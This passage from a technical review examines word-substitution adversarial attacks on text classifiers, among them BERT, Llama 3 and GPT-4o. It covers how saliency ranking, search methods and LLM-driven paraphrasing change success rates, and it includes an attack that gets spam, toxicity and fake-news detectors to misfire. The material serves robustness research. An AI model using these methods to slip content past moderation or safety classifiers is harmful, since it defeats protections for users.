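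The news group provides much weaker evidence. The classifier still labelled 69% of the altered texts correctly, so most were not adversarial examples. The workers also disagreed with the official label on more than a third of the original texts, which makes a change in meaning hard to detect. Ren and colleagues did not run the test on Yahoo! Answers, where workers would have chosen among ten categories and where PWWS replaced the most words.

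### Transfer to other classifiers

Ren and colleagues also tested whether texts altered to fool one classifier would fool others. They took IMDB reviews that PWWS had altered to fool the word CNN and ran them through three other networks trained on the same dataset. One had an extra layer, one started from pretrained word embeddings, and one was the bidirectional LSTM. They show the results only as bar charts, without exact figures.

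On two of the three networks, PWWS's adversarial texts transferred slightly worse than those from some of the other attacks tested. The PWWS paper points out that PWWS had replaced only 3.81% of the words, while the other attacks had replaced 14% to 22%. When every attack had to replace 10%, PWWS transferred best. Replacing fewer words probably hurt transfer because PWWS stops as soon as the network it is attacking changes its label, which leaves the text only just across that network's decision boundary. A network with a slightly different boundary may still classify the text correctly, and further replacements push it across both boundaries.

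Yang and colleagues give an average length of 227 words for IMDB reviews. At that length, a 10% rate means replacing about 23 words instead of nine. The workers had judged the lightly altered reviews, so their judgments do not cover the versions that transferred best. The test also used one dataset and small networks of similar design, so it is a poor guide to whether PWWS examples transfer to larger language models.

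### Later variants

Later attacks kept parts of PWWS but changed the order of replacement, the candidate words or the way of choosing among them. Yang and colleagues keep its rule for picking the best replacement for each word but drop the fixed order and the saliency term. Their attack starts with the most damaging single replacement, tests it with each of the others, keeps the most damaging pair, and continues in this way. It can therefore skip a word that ranked second on the original text if replacing that word adds little to the effect of the first replacement.

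They tested this change separately by using only WordNet synonyms of single words and allowing at most 20 replacements per text. The new order beat PWWS on all seven combinations of dataset and network, with success rates 0.6 to 5.5 percentage points higher and fewer words replaced. Against the word CNN on IMDB, it succeeded on 95.58% of the reviews with an average of 4.5 replacements, while PWWS succeeded on 90.56% with 5.87. Because the new order both ignores saliency and adapts to earlier replacements, the experiment can't separate the two effects, but it does show that an attack can work at least as well without saliency.

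Adding candidates from HowNet helped more than the new order did, raising the success rate by a further 1 to 20 points, with the largest gains on Yahoo! Answers. The full attack also replaces some pairs of words as a unit. For example, it changes "baseball player" to "ballplayer", whereas replacing single words had produced "cubicle player". Replacing pairs lowered the success rate by 0.7 to 2.4 points on AG's News and Yahoo! Answers but made the texts read better. The full attack is slower than PWWS, taking 2.87 hours against the word CNN and 8.45 against an LSTM on AG's News, compared with 1.05 and 2.62 for PWWS.

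Waghela, Rakshit and Sen (2024), in *A Modified Word Saliency-Based Adversarial Attack on Text Classification Models*, change how PWWS chooses among candidate replacements. They use BERT to find candidates that fit the surrounding words, then pick the one that keeps the whole text most similar to the original. They report that the modified attack lowers the word CNN's accuracy on AG's News to 50.45%, compared with 56.72% for PWWS, while replacing slightly fewer words.

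There are good reasons to doubt this comparison. The figures for PWWS are nearly identical to those from 2019, so they may have been copied rather than rerun. The paper also wrongly describes PWWS as picking replacements at random and allowing antonyms. And an attack that chooses the most similar candidate over the most damaging one should need more replacements, not fewer. The similarity check also doesn't seem very strict. In one example, "new Conan" becomes "raw Conan" and "Van Damme" becomes "vanguard damme".

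*TSCheater* (Cao, Gesang and colleagues, 2024) is the variant that differs most from PWWS. It attacks classifiers of Tibetan text by replacing syllables or words with ones that look similar, rather than with synonyms. To find candidates, the researchers turned 18,833 Tibetan syllables into images, measured how similar each pair of images was, and kept only close matches. The attack then computes S, ΔP* and H for syllables or words exactly as PWWS does.

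A Tibetan attack that replaces syllables with lookalikes lowered the accuracy of four BERT-style models by 47 to 57 points on news titles sorted into twelve categories, and by 28 to 45 points on texts labelled positive or negative. An earlier Tibetan attack, which took its candidate replacements from a language model, lowered accuracy more on the sentiment texts, but it changed more letters and its results looked less like the originals. A lookalike syllable resembles a typing error more than a synonym, so texts altered this way would probably break PWWS's original rule against misspellings.

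## How much does attacking the salient words first help an attack?

Attacking the most salient words first usually helps, but often only slightly. The benefit depends on how many replacements the attacker can choose from and how much of the text they may change. Researchers measure it by running the same attack on the same texts and varying the order in which the attack changes words. Comparisons between published attacks rarely isolate the effect of this order, because the attacks usually also differ in their synonyms or similarity filters.

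### Three word orders on six classifiers

Ren and colleagues compared PWWS with two simpler attacks, one that replaced words from left to right and one that replaced them in order of saliency. All three took candidate replacements from the same sources and picked the one that most lowered the true label's probability. The table gives each network's accuracy after the attack, followed by the replacement rate.

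| Dataset | Network | Left to right | Saliency | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Word CNN | 10.00%, 15.06% | 9.64%, 14.38% | 5.50%, 3.81% |
| IMDB | Bidirectional LSTM | 3.57%, 4.34% | 3.93%, 4.68% | 2.00%, 3.38% |
| AG's News | Character CNN | 58.50%, 26.46% | 62.45%, 21.94% | 56.30%, 18.93% |
| AG's News | Word CNN | 60.70%, 20.28% | 59.70%, 20.21% | 56.72%, 16.76% |
| Yahoo! Answers | LSTM | 62.50%, 37.14% | 62.50%, 39.75% | 53.00%, 35.10% |
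| Yahoo! Answers | Word CNN | 69.15%, 30.06% | 66.67%, 30.42% | 57.71%, 25.43% |

Attacking words in saliency order did no better overall than attacking them from left to right. It lowered accuracy further on three networks, tied on one and did worse on two, and the average difference was under 0.1 percentage points. The largest difference was on the character CNN, where the left-to-right attack lowered accuracy more but also changed more words. PWWS lowered accuracy the most on all six networks, by about 5.5 points more on average than the left-to-right attack, and replaced fewer words.

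Some of these gaps may amount to only one or two texts. The paper reports 2,000 adversarial examples per attack, but 9.64% of 2,000 is not a whole number. The word CNN's accuracies on AG's News and Yahoo! Answers all correspond to whole numbers out of 201. If that was the sample size, the network still labelled 122 AG's News texts correctly after the left-to-right attack, 120 after the saliency attack and 114 after PWWS. These differences could easily be due to chance. On Yahoo! Answers the numbers would be 139, 134 and 116, so PWWS's lead there is probably real.

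The paper also includes an attack called Random, which left the word CNN with an accuracy of 45.36% on IMDB. Random picks its synonyms at random, so this result doesn't show the effect of random order alone. The attack also seems to work from left to right in the one review that the paper prints in full for every attack, since it changes many words up to a certain point and none after it. Random did 9 to 35 points worse than the left-to-right attack, so choosing the synonym carefully seems to matter more than the order.

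That review gave a film 1/10, and PWWS succeeded by changing only the rating. The saliency attack changed 16 other words, including "nose" to "nozzle" and "story" to "taradiddle", and flipped the label before it reached the rating. The rating therefore ranked below those words in saliency, although changing it alone would have flipped the label.

The left-to-right attack made 19 replacements. The 18th changed the rating, but the attack still needed one more, so some earlier replacements had apparently worked against it. In *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2021) object to replacing words in a fixed order because the top-ranked words are not always the most damaging combination.

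The simpler attacks also seem to differ from PWWS in how they choose synonyms, as well as in the order in which they replace words. In the printed review, one of them replaced "small" with "humble" and the other replaced it with "belittled", so both probably chose each synonym after making the earlier replacements. PWWS chooses all its synonyms using the original text.

### Random order with three sets of replacements

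In a cleaner test in 2020, Yoo and colleagues compared saliency order, measured with the unknown-word token, to random order, keeping the candidates, filters and replacement rule the same. They attacked BERT and an LSTM on Yelp reviews and short film reviews, and only BERT on SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the classifier judges whether the second sentence follows from the first. Each cell gives the success rate in saliency order, then in random order.

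| Victim and dataset | Embedding neighbours | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Yelp | 33.2%, 29.9% | 55.3%, 53.9% | 92.3%, 72.3% |
| BERT, short film reviews | 17.8%, 17.6% | 55.6%, 53.4% | 53.6%, 48.8% |
| BERT, SNLI | 19.3%, 18.3% | 47.3%, 46.2% | 85.1%, 82.6% |
| LSTM, Yelp | 49.3%, 47.4% | 75.8%, 74.6% | 95.2%, 88.3% |
| LSTM, short film reviews | 35.8%, 34.4% | 72.0%, 71.8% | 81.0%, 68.0% |

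Saliency order did better in all 15 cases. Its average lead was 1.6 points with embedding neighbours, 1.2 with WordNet and 9.4 with HowNet, which has many more candidates. The smallest gaps mean little, since a gap of 0.2 points on the 500 film reviews is a difference of one text.

Ranking the words also takes queries. Against BERT on Yelp with WordNet, the saliency attack averaged 232 queries and the random one 118, so it used almost twice as many to gain 1.4 points. With HowNet, the saliency attack needed 344 queries, compared with 279 for the random one, and gained 20 points. Random order does better if the attacker can send only a few queries, because it starts replacing words at once, but saliency order overtakes it with any larger number of queries.

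PWWS beat random order by more than plain saliency did. Its average lead over random order was 3.5 points with embedding neighbours, 3.4 with WordNet and 15.8 with HowNet. Part of this lead comes from testing every replacement in advance. Yoo and colleagues still question whether PWWS is worth using. In 8 of the 15 cases it needed more queries than the greedy search, whose success rate was about 1.5 points higher on average.

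Ranking words by a poor importance score can be worse than attacking them in random order. Yoo and colleagues also ranked words by the size of the loss gradient at each word, which requires white-box access. Against BERT on SNLI with HowNet substitutions, attacks using this ranking succeeded on 68.4% of the texts, compared with 82.6% for random order. The gradient only captures the effect of small changes to a word's embedding, but a synonym's embedding may lie some distance away, in a direction that has little effect on the loss.

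The order had a clearer effect on the number of words changed. The comparison covers only texts that every attack flipped. On Yelp with WordNet, the attacker changed 11.16% of the words in random order, 9.02% in saliency order and 6.10% with PWWS. With HowNet, it changed 7.46%, 4.73% and 3.11%. Random order also made the altered texts read less naturally. With WordNet, their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, rose by 125% in random order, 92% in saliency order and 66% with PWWS.

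### Why a longer list makes the order matter more

The similarity filters probably explain much of the difference between HowNet and the other two sources. Yoo and colleagues compared each altered text with the original and rejected any replacement that lowered the similarity score below 0.9. Every replacement that doesn't help the attack therefore uses up some of the change that the filter permits.

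When few words have an acceptable replacement, an attacker soon tries them all, whatever the order. Success then depends mainly on whether one of those replacements, or some combination of them, is harmful. But if most words have acceptable replacements, an attacker working in random order may use up the permitted change on harmless replacements before reaching a word that matters. Attacking the salient words first helps to avoid this. Yoo and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but a replication a year later fits it.

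Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, counted how many candidates the strict filter on embedding neighbours leaves. The average was only 0.72 per word, and only 2.63 even among words with at least one. These are upper limits, because the attack also checks the part of speech and the similarity of the whole text. They attacked BERT with these restrictions and again found little difference between saliency order and random order. Saliency order succeeded on 17.8% of short film reviews and random order on 16.8%. On SNLI, the figures were 19.6% and 18.3%.

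They then removed all the restrictions and let the attacker choose from each word's 50 nearest neighbours. Attacks in both orders succeeded on at least 99.6% of the texts in both datasets, so the order affected only the number of changes. On the film reviews, the attacker replaced 20.2% of the words in random order and 16.6% in saliency order, using about 150 to 170 queries. PWWS replaced 10.0% but used 894 queries. Even with a long list of candidates, then, the order can decide whether an attack succeeds only if something also restricts the attacker's changes.

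Berger and colleagues also tried choosing both the word order and the replacements at random. With the restrictions, this attack flipped 11.5% of the film reviews, compared with 16.8% when only the order was random. Without the restrictions, it flipped 68.3% but changed about half the words. Choosing replacements at random weakened the attack far more than dropping the saliency order did, as in the 2019 experiment.

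They conclude that these benchmarks are unsuitable for comparing search methods, because the classifiers are so easy to fool and the strict filters leave so few replacements to search. This criticism also applies to the one-point gaps between saliency and random order, since even an excellent ranking could not have gained much with so few replacements.

### When the attacker may change only a few words

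Jin and colleagues found a much larger benefit from ranking when they tested TextFooler on BERT in 2019. They compared the ranked attack with one that replaced the same share of words, chosen at random.

| Dataset | Original accuracy | After ranked attack | After random attack | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 86.0% | 11.5% | 68.3% | 16.7% |
| AG's News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 80.8% | 22.0% |
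| SNLI | 89.4% | 4.0% | 59.2% | 18.5% |

TextFooler's ranked attack flipped about 87% of the correctly classified film reviews, and its random version flipped about 21%. These results don't contradict those of Yoo and colleagues, whose random attack could continue through the text if its first replacements failed. TextFooler's random version could change only as many words as the ranked attack had needed, or about three in a 20-word review. Three randomly chosen words will often miss the ones that matter. The test shows how much ranking helps under a tight limit, but the limit favours the ranked attack because it was set from that attack's results.

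The benefit of attacking salient words first also depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who only wants to get a message past a filter may not care whether it takes three replacements or six. But if a person will read the message closely, the extra replacements could reveal the attack.

In 2020, Li and colleagues tested BERT-Attack on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs like SNLI's but from more varied sources. They didn't fix the number of changes, and they included an attack that starts with the least important words. BERT's accuracy before any attack was 85.1%.

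| Order | Accuracy after attack | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first | 7.9% | 8.8% |
| Random | 20.2% | 12.2% |
| Least important first | 27.2% | 15.0% |

Starting from the bottom of the ranking, the attack still flipped about 68% of the labels that BERT had originally got right, compared with 91% when it started from the top. It could move up to more important words if the first replacements failed, so the result does not prove that unimportant words were enough. But the attacked sentences averaged 11 to 21 words, and 15% of that is about two or three words, so many attacks must have succeeded well before reaching the top of the ranking.

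### Importance and replacement effect on their own

*A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) tests other orders for attacking the words, using PWWS's WordNet synonyms, a part-of-speech check and no similarity filter. The victim model is again BERT. Each cell gives the success rate, the share of words changed and the average number of queries.

| Dataset | Random order | PWWS |
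|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 90.5%, 13.3%, 508 | 97.5%, 5.2%, 1,584 |
| Yelp | 87.3%, 15.0%, 306 | 93.8%, 7.3%, 1,014 |
| MNLI | 88.8%, 14.3%, 60 | 96.8%, 7.1%, 190 |

Attacking words in random order succeeded about nine times in ten with a third of the queries, but it changed at least twice as many words. In a 215-word IMDB review, that means about 29 words instead of 11. Many readers would probably notice 29 awkward synonyms, so some of the random attack's successes may not be adversarial examples.

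The same study also tests importance and replacement effect separately. The researchers scored importance using the attention weights of another network, trained on a different dataset, rather than the victim classifier. These weights determine how much each word counts in that network's answer. To estimate the replacement effect with fewer tests, the researchers grouped similar candidates and tested one from each group. Each cell gives the success rate and the share of words changed.

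| Dataset | Importance only | Replacement effect only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 94.0%, 9.3% | 95.3%, 8.0% | 96.4%, 7.5% |
| Yelp | 91.0%, 11.0% | 90.2%, 10.2% | 92.6%, 9.8% |
| MNLI | 92.4%, 11.7% | 94.3%, 10.1% | 95.1%, 9.6% |

Ranking by replacement effect worked better than ranking by importance on two of the three datasets and needed fewer changes on all three. Adding importance to the ranking raised the success rate by another 0.8 to 2.4 points. Saliency measured on the victim model might have added more than attention weights from another network. Still, the result is consistent with the PWWS experiments, where ranking by saliency alone gained almost nothing and the improvement came from taking the replacement into account.

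An attacker can also learn from earlier attacks which words are worth replacing. *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* (2022) fits a simple statistical model to the attacker's successful and unsuccessful queries. The model estimates how much each word contributes to a successful attack. The attacker then ranks the words of the next text by these estimates, so a word with low saliency can rank highly.

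### Other tasks and newer models

The benefit varies widely in tests on other kinds of attack. *LimeAttack* (2023) covers an attacker who sees only the predicted label and may send at most 1,000 queries. The attack ranks words by their estimated importance using LIME, the explanation method that deletes many words at a time. Attacking words in random order instead lowered the success rate against BERT by 9% on one set of short film reviews and 6% on another, and the attacker had to change more words.

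Attacking the salient words first helped much more in *Breaking BERT* (2021), where the victim model finds the names of people, places and organisations in a sentence. The attacker changed the words around a name so that the model would mislabel it. The success rate was 37.3% with importance ranking and 9.5% without it. This may be because most words in a sentence have little bearing on how the model labels one particular name, so changing words at random would often have little effect. Unusually, the unranked attack also changed fewer words, 6.9% against 13.8%, perhaps because it succeeded only on the easiest sentences.

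*Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025) also found a large benefit, in an attack on detectors of machine-written text. The success rate fell by 20.81 points when the researchers picked at random which words and word pieces to alter, instead of choosing them by importance. The attack is not limited to synonyms, and restricting it to them weakened it. As with HowNet, ranking seems to have helped most where the attacker had many ways to change the text.

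*Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) extends this kind of comparison to larger models. The researchers kept a WordNet replacement rule fixed and varied only how the attack selected words, using 1,000 texts from each dataset. The six victim models ranged from DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, to Llama 3, a large language model from 2024. The researchers aimed to reduce the number of queries, which for a long text can be a stronger reason to improve the ranking than raising the success rate by a point or two.

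## How can an attack succeed through words of low saliency?

An attack can succeed through words of low saliency because saliency is measured by blanking out one word at a time in the original text. A synonym affects a classifier differently from a blank, several words can carry the same evidence, and each replacement changes how much the remaining words matter.

### A synonym is not a blank

Let F be the true label's probability, e_w the embedding of a word w, and ∇F the gradient of F with respect to that embedding. If the changes are small, removing w or replacing it with w′ changes F by approximately

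removal: (e_neutral − e_w) · ∇F

replacement: (e_w′ − e_w) · ∇F.

The gradient is the same in both lines, but removal moves the embedding towards the neutral token, while replacement moves it towards the synonym. Ranking words by the effect of removing them can therefore give a different order from ranking them by the effect of replacing them.

Suppose embeddings consist of two numbers, the neutral token is (0, 0), and the gradient is (0.1, 0.3) for both of these words:

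| Word | Embedding | Synonym's embedding | Change in F on removal | Change in F on replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, −1) | (2.7, −1.9) | 0 | −0.30 |
| B | (1, 1) | (1.9, 0.7) | −0.40 | 0 |

Saliency ranks B first, but only replacing A does any damage. The two synonyms are equally far from the words they replace, so the difference comes from direction alone. The earlier example of "film" and "flick" works the same way.

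Two synonyms of one word can also have very different effects. Ni, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction*, give an example from a classifier that sorts short texts into six emotions. When "beautiful" replaced "wonderful" in "made a wonderful new friend", the classifier gave the correct label a probability of 94%, but when "lovely" replaced it, the probability was 0.80%. The saliency of "wonderful" is the same whichever synonym replaces it.

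Sometimes an attack succeeds mainly because of the word it inserts. In *Normal vs. Adversarial*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) attacked classifiers that decide how two people or things named in a sentence are related. One sentence began "Actress Mia Farrow had Vidal Sassoon give her the look", and the classifier correctly found no listed relation between the two names. HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to find replacements, changed "had" to "birth", and the classifier labelled them as parent and child. In the training data, "birth" often appeared in sentences with that label. Li, Chen and colleagues found a similar association between the new word and the wrong label in 58% of the 3,868 successful HotFlip examples they examined. "Birth" is not a synonym of "had", so the share would probably be lower for attacks restricted to synonyms.

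Shen and colleagues argue that saliency and vulnerability are closely connected. An attacker who follows the gradient moves a word's embedding further when its gradient is larger, so the attack disturbs the salient words most. This is true if the attacker can move embeddings freely, but a real attacker must choose from a few existing words, whose embeddings may not lie in the direction of the gradient. In the table, A and B have the same gradient, and so the same saliency by this measure, but only A has a harmful synonym.

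### Words that back each other up

Suppose a film-review classifier computes

P(positive) = σ(z), with z = −2 + 4 · max(a, b),

where a is 1 if the review contains "gripping" and 0 if it doesn't, and b does the same for "brilliant". If the review contains both words, z is 2 and P is 0.88. Blanking out either one leaves the maximum at 1, so both words have a saliency of zero. Blanking out both lowers z to −2 and P to 0.12.

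The replacement effect ΔP* has the same weakness. If the classifier doesn't treat any allowed synonym as praise, replacing either word on its own still leaves P at 0.88. Both words have a PWWS score of zero, so PWWS reaches them only after replacing every word with a positive score. The attack may still succeed, but only after several unnecessary changes.

Long reviews often repeat their verdict, so this kind of redundancy is probably common in them. Developers may even encourage it. *Disentangled Text Representation Learning with Information-Theoretic Perspective for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) gives three examples chosen to show its method working. In one, BERT relied mostly on the word "hopeless" and made an error when TextFooler replaced it, while a classifier trained with the paper's method used most of the words in the text and kept the correct label. Spreading the evidence across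 more words should make a single replacement less harmful, but fewer words then stand out, so a saliency ranking is a weaker guide to which combination of replacements would change the label.

### Saliency changes during the attack

In the same example, replacing "gripping" raises the saliency of "brilliant" from 0 to 0.76, but a ranking computed on the original text still puts "brilliant" at the bottom.

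A word can also lose its saliency. Suppose that

z = −1 + 2 · min(a, b) + 1.5 · c,

where a and b stand for the two words of "top notch" and c stands for "lovely". The first two count only when they appear together. With all three present, P is 0.92. Blanking out "top" or "notch" lowers it to 0.62, and blanking out "lovely" lowers it to 0.73, so the ranking puts "top" and "notch" ahead of "lovely".

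If the available synonyms have no weight, replacing "top" lowers P to 0.62, and replacing "notch" then does nothing because the phrase is already broken. Replacing "lovely" lowers P to 0.27. The attacker has made three replacements when replacing "top" and "lovely" would have been enough. Yang and colleagues make a stronger claim, that replacing the three top-ranked words may fail even when replacing only the first and third would succeed. This can happen if the second replacement counteracts the other two.

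Recomputing saliency after every replacement, as Meng and Wattenhofer do, would avoid the wasted change to "notch". It would help less with "gripping" and "brilliant", because neither has any saliency until the other is gone.

### Searching over replacements

Beam search skips the saliency ranking and tests replacements directly. In the version that Yoo and colleagues describe, it tries every allowed replacement of every word and keeps the b texts with the lowest probability for the true label. It then repeats the process on those b texts. The greedy search is the special case where b is 1.

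Because beam search tests actual replacements and retests them after each change, it can find a harmful synonym for a word with no saliency. It can still miss words that lower P only when replaced together. Replacing "gripping" alone leaves P at 0.88, so the search discards the resulting text if it finds b others with even a slightly lower probability.

The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes a proof that, for some text classifiers, greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible result. Such guarantees normally assume diminishing returns, meaning that a replacement never does more damage after other replacements than before them. The example breaks this assumption because replacing "brilliant" does not lower the probability before "gripping" is replaced, but lowers it by 0.76 afterwards.

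Yoo and colleagues suspect that attacks on networks like BERT are close to diminishing returns. In their tests, increasing b from 1 to 8 raised the success rate by only 0.2 to 6.4 percentage points. Words that back each other up may therefore be less of an obstacle than the example suggests, although eight texts may be too few to find many such combinations.

### Genetic algorithms and particle swarms

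A genetic algorithm keeps a population of altered texts and combines the more damaging ones. Yoo and colleagues implement a 2018 attack of this kind with 60 texts and at most 20 rounds. The attack first makes 60 copies of the original, picks a random word in each, and gives that word its most damaging replacement. A word's chance of being picked is proportional to its number of synonyms, regardless of its saliency, so a word with ten synonyms is ten times as likely to be picked as a word with one.

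In each later round, the attack keeps the best text and fills the other 59 places with new ones. To make a new text, it draws two parents, favouring the more damaging texts, mixes their words, and then replaces another word chosen at random. It stops as soon as one text fools the classifier.

Mixing texts helps when either of two words is enough to support the correct label. One text may have lost "gripping" and another "brilliant". The model still gives the correct label a probability of 0.88 for each, the same as for the original, so neither is less likely than an unaltered copy to be chosen as a parent. If a new text inherits both changes, the probability of the correct label falls to 0.12.

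Particle swarm optimisation also uses 60 texts and up to 20 rounds in these tests. For each text, it generates all possible one-word changes and draws one. It then mixes the result with the best earlier version of that text and the best text found by the whole swarm. As in the genetic algorithm, mixing can combine changes that do nothing on their own.

### Sampling the words at random

Ni and colleagues object to changing words in strict order of saliency because it tests so few combinations. In a 20-word text, an attacker who follows a ranking tries the first word, then the first two, and so on up to all 20. That covers 20 of the 1,048,575 (2^20 − 1) possible sets of words to change. They also object that the attacker has to decide in advance how many words to change, but this objection doesn't apply to PWWS or TextFooler, which continue until the label changes.

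They illustrate their argument with the sentence "I do not like this movie because I hate thrillers". PWWS changed the three most salient words, "movie", "not" and "hate", but the classifier still labelled the sentence negative. Their own attack changed only "because" to "as", and the label became positive. On their scale, the saliency of "because" is −0.1 and that of "movie" is 14.1. The attack clearly succeeded through a word of low saliency, but this is a single example chosen to favour their method.

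Their Reversible Jump Attack uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that repeatedly proposes a random change and then decides whether to accept it. It scores each altered text x′ by

π(x′) ∝ (1 − P(y | x′)) × Sim(x, x′),

where Sim is the similarity between the two texts according to a sentence encoder. A high score means that the text damages the classifier's answer while staying close to the original.

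At each step, the attack first decides whether to alter one more word or restore one. It alters another with probability

e^U / (e^U + e^C),

where U is the total saliency of the unchanged words and C that of the changed ones. It then picks the word at random, giving all unchanged words the same chance. The replacement is also random, drawn from words that HowNet lists as related and that a language model considers likely in that position. Saliency therefore influences how many words the attack changes, but not which word it changes next.

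The attack accepts the proposal with probability

min{1, [π(x′) q(x_t | x′)] / [π(x_t) q(x′ | x_t)]},

where x_t is the current text and q is the probability of proposing one text from the other. A change that does nothing on its own has a good chance of surviving. If replacing "gripping" leaves P at 0.88 and lowers the similarity from 1 to 0.95, π falls by only 5%. Apart from the correction for q, the attack would accept this change 95% of the time, and replacing "brilliant" could then flip the label.

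In a second stage, the attack tries to restore changed words, each with probability 1/(1 + e^I), where I is the word's saliency. This probability is 50% for a word with a saliency of 0 and 12% for a word with a saliency of 2. The attack then accepts or rejects the result by a similar rule. The changes that remain in the final text are therefore probably more concentrated on salient words than the random choice in the first stage would suggest.

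Ni and colleagues report that their attack outperformed PWWS and the other attacks they tested, but it also uses different replacements. In one of their tests, the success rate ranged from 83.1% to 93.8% when they changed only the source of the replacements. The comparison therefore can't show how much choosing words at random helps.

### Ranking by past success and attacking with labels alone

The attack in *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* ranks words by past success instead of saliency, and it chooses which replacements to test by the direction in which they move the embedding. It finds the replacement that lowered the classifier's confidence most and records the direction from the old word's embedding to the new one's. For the next word, it starts with about 100 neighbouring words and tests only the 30 or so whose direction is most similar to the recorded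 one. This is a practical way to account for the difference between the effect of removing a word and the effect of replacing it.

When the researchers added only the learned ranking to TextFooler on IMDB, the average number of queries fell from 1,134 to 430, but the share of words changed rose from 6.1% to 8.7%. The ranking may have selected more words that mattered little. When they added only the directional choice of replacements, the share fell from 6.1% to 4.2%, which suggests that choosing a good replacement mattered more than the ranking for limiting changes to the text.

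Label-only attacks can work without ranking words. The attacker can replace words at random until the label changes, then restore as many as possible without bringing back the correct label. In the example, the random phase may replace both "gripping" and "brilliant". Restoring either one brings back the correct label, so the attacker leaves both changed. The attack therefore keeps the replacements that matter in the altered text, including some for words that had no saliency in the original.

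A word's saliency also depends on the measure. *Saliency Attention and Semantic Similarity-Driven Adversarial Perturbation* (2024) describes an attack that combines gradients with a network's attention scores, because gradients alone can miss words that matter in context. Goyal and colleagues mention attacks that target words with the highest or lowest attention scores. A defence that protects the top words under one measure may therefore miss words that an attacker finds with another.

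### Changes other than replacing a word

An inserted word has no saliency in the original text because it isn't there. An attacker can leave every original word unchanged and add words that favour another label strongly enough to outweigh them. Yang and colleagues describe universal triggers, short sequences that push a classifier towards a chosen label when attached to almost any text. The search for a trigger starts from a random sequence and improves it using gradients, often producing nonsense to a human reader. They also describe an attack that misled reading-comprehension systems by adding a sentence to a passage. It needed about 50 handwritten rules to build its sentences.

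A replacement can work much like an insertion. *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which replacing the word "I" with "Excellent" changed a commercial sentiment service's output from negative to positive. Most of the effect probably came from adding "Excellent", since a pronoun carries little sentiment. The replacement also breaks the grammar, so it wouldn't qualify as a synonym attack.

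Saliency can predict the damage from misspellings well. If a classifier has a fixed list of whole words, it treats "nosie" as an unknown word, just as if the attacker had blanked out "noise". The effect of the misspelling then equals the word's saliency, provided that the neutral token is the unknown-word token. Misspelling a word with no saliency would do nothing on its own, but misspelling several words that provide the same evidence could still change the label.

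BERT splits unfamiliar words into smaller pieces, so a misspelling may add misleading evidence as well as remove the original word. Classifiers that read individual characters are also vulnerable to changes in single letters. In one example from the 2019 survey of adversarial attacks on images, graphs and text, the attacker used gradients to find a letter that changed the predicted topic when replaced. Importance still helps some attacks that aren't limited to whole words, such as the one on detectors of machine-written text in *Iron Sharpens Iron*.

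A paraphrase changes many words at once and may change their order. It can remove "gripping" and "brilliant" together even if neither is salient, and it often leaves no clear match between old and new words. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know which words are salient, though the paraphrase has to keep the text's meaning.

Language models can now write such paraphrases and revise them when they fail. *From Insight to Exploit* (Sultana, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which one model proposes reasons for the victim model's answer, a second turns those reasons into instructions, and a third rewrites the text. A fourth checks whether the result is similar enough to the original. If the attempt fails, the models try again, for up to eight rounds. The attacker sees only the label that the victim model outputs.

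This attack succeeded against GPT-4o on 47% to 97% of the texts, depending on the dataset. The tasks were detecting spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. An earlier attack that also used language models but made less targeted changes, such as typos and synonyms, succeeded on at most about 1%. Explaining the victim's answer partly serves the same purpose as ranking words by importance, but the explanation can also concern tone or subject.

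The success rates may include texts whose correct label changed. A toxic comment rewritten in a milder tone may no longer be toxic, and a small change to a false claim can make it true. Sultana and colleagues used a language model to judge similarity during the attack, but they found that Llama-3-70B gave high scores even to much shorter texts that kept only fragments of the original.

### Has anyone measured the saliency of the changed words?

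Few studies report the saliency of the words that an attack changed. The published measurements cover only some of the families:

| Kind of attack | Saliency of the changed words |
|---|---|
| PWWS, TextFooler and HotFlip | Measured in relation extraction |
| Human attackers | Measured on film reviews |
| Reversible Jump Attack | Given for one example sentence |
| Genetic algorithm and particle swarm | Apparently not measured |
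| Beam search | Apparently not measured |
| Ranking by past success | Apparently not measured |
| Label-only attacks | Apparently not measured |
| Insertions and misspellings | Apparently not measured |
| Paraphrases and texts rewritten by language models | Apparently not measured |

Li, Chen and colleagues used integrated gradients to measure word saliency on two relation-extraction datasets. Their attacks could change any token except the two names whose relation was being classified. Across the attacks, datasets and networks, 8% to 37% of the successful examples changed none of the three most salient tokens. For TextFooler against BERT on one dataset, this was true of about 12,700 of the 34,892 successful examples.

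The attacks clearly favoured salient tokens, but the 63% to 92% range overstates this preference. They changed about four to seven tokens per sentence on average. In a sentence with 25 replaceable tokens, changing four at random would hit at least one of the three most salient about 42% of the time. Li, Chen and colleagues also found that most of the changed tokens had low saliency, because most tokens in a sentence do.

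Many of those low-saliency changes may have been unnecessary, since neither PWWS nor TextFooler restores words once the attack has succeeded. Testing this would require restoring the words one at a time and checking whether the wrong label remains. The examples in which the three most salient tokens were unchanged are better evidence that an attack can succeed through low-saliency words, though the fourth or fifth most salient token may still strongly affect the classifier's output.

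*Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, 2022) analyses 170 film reviews that 43 crowd workers altered to attack a RoBERTa classifier. The workers could see which words had high saliency, but a word's saliency had almost no correlation with how early they replaced it (r = −0.05). Successful attacks tended to involve more salient words, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.26). The correlation between the saliency of the replaced words and the resulting drop in the classifier's confidence was weaker still (r = 0.12).

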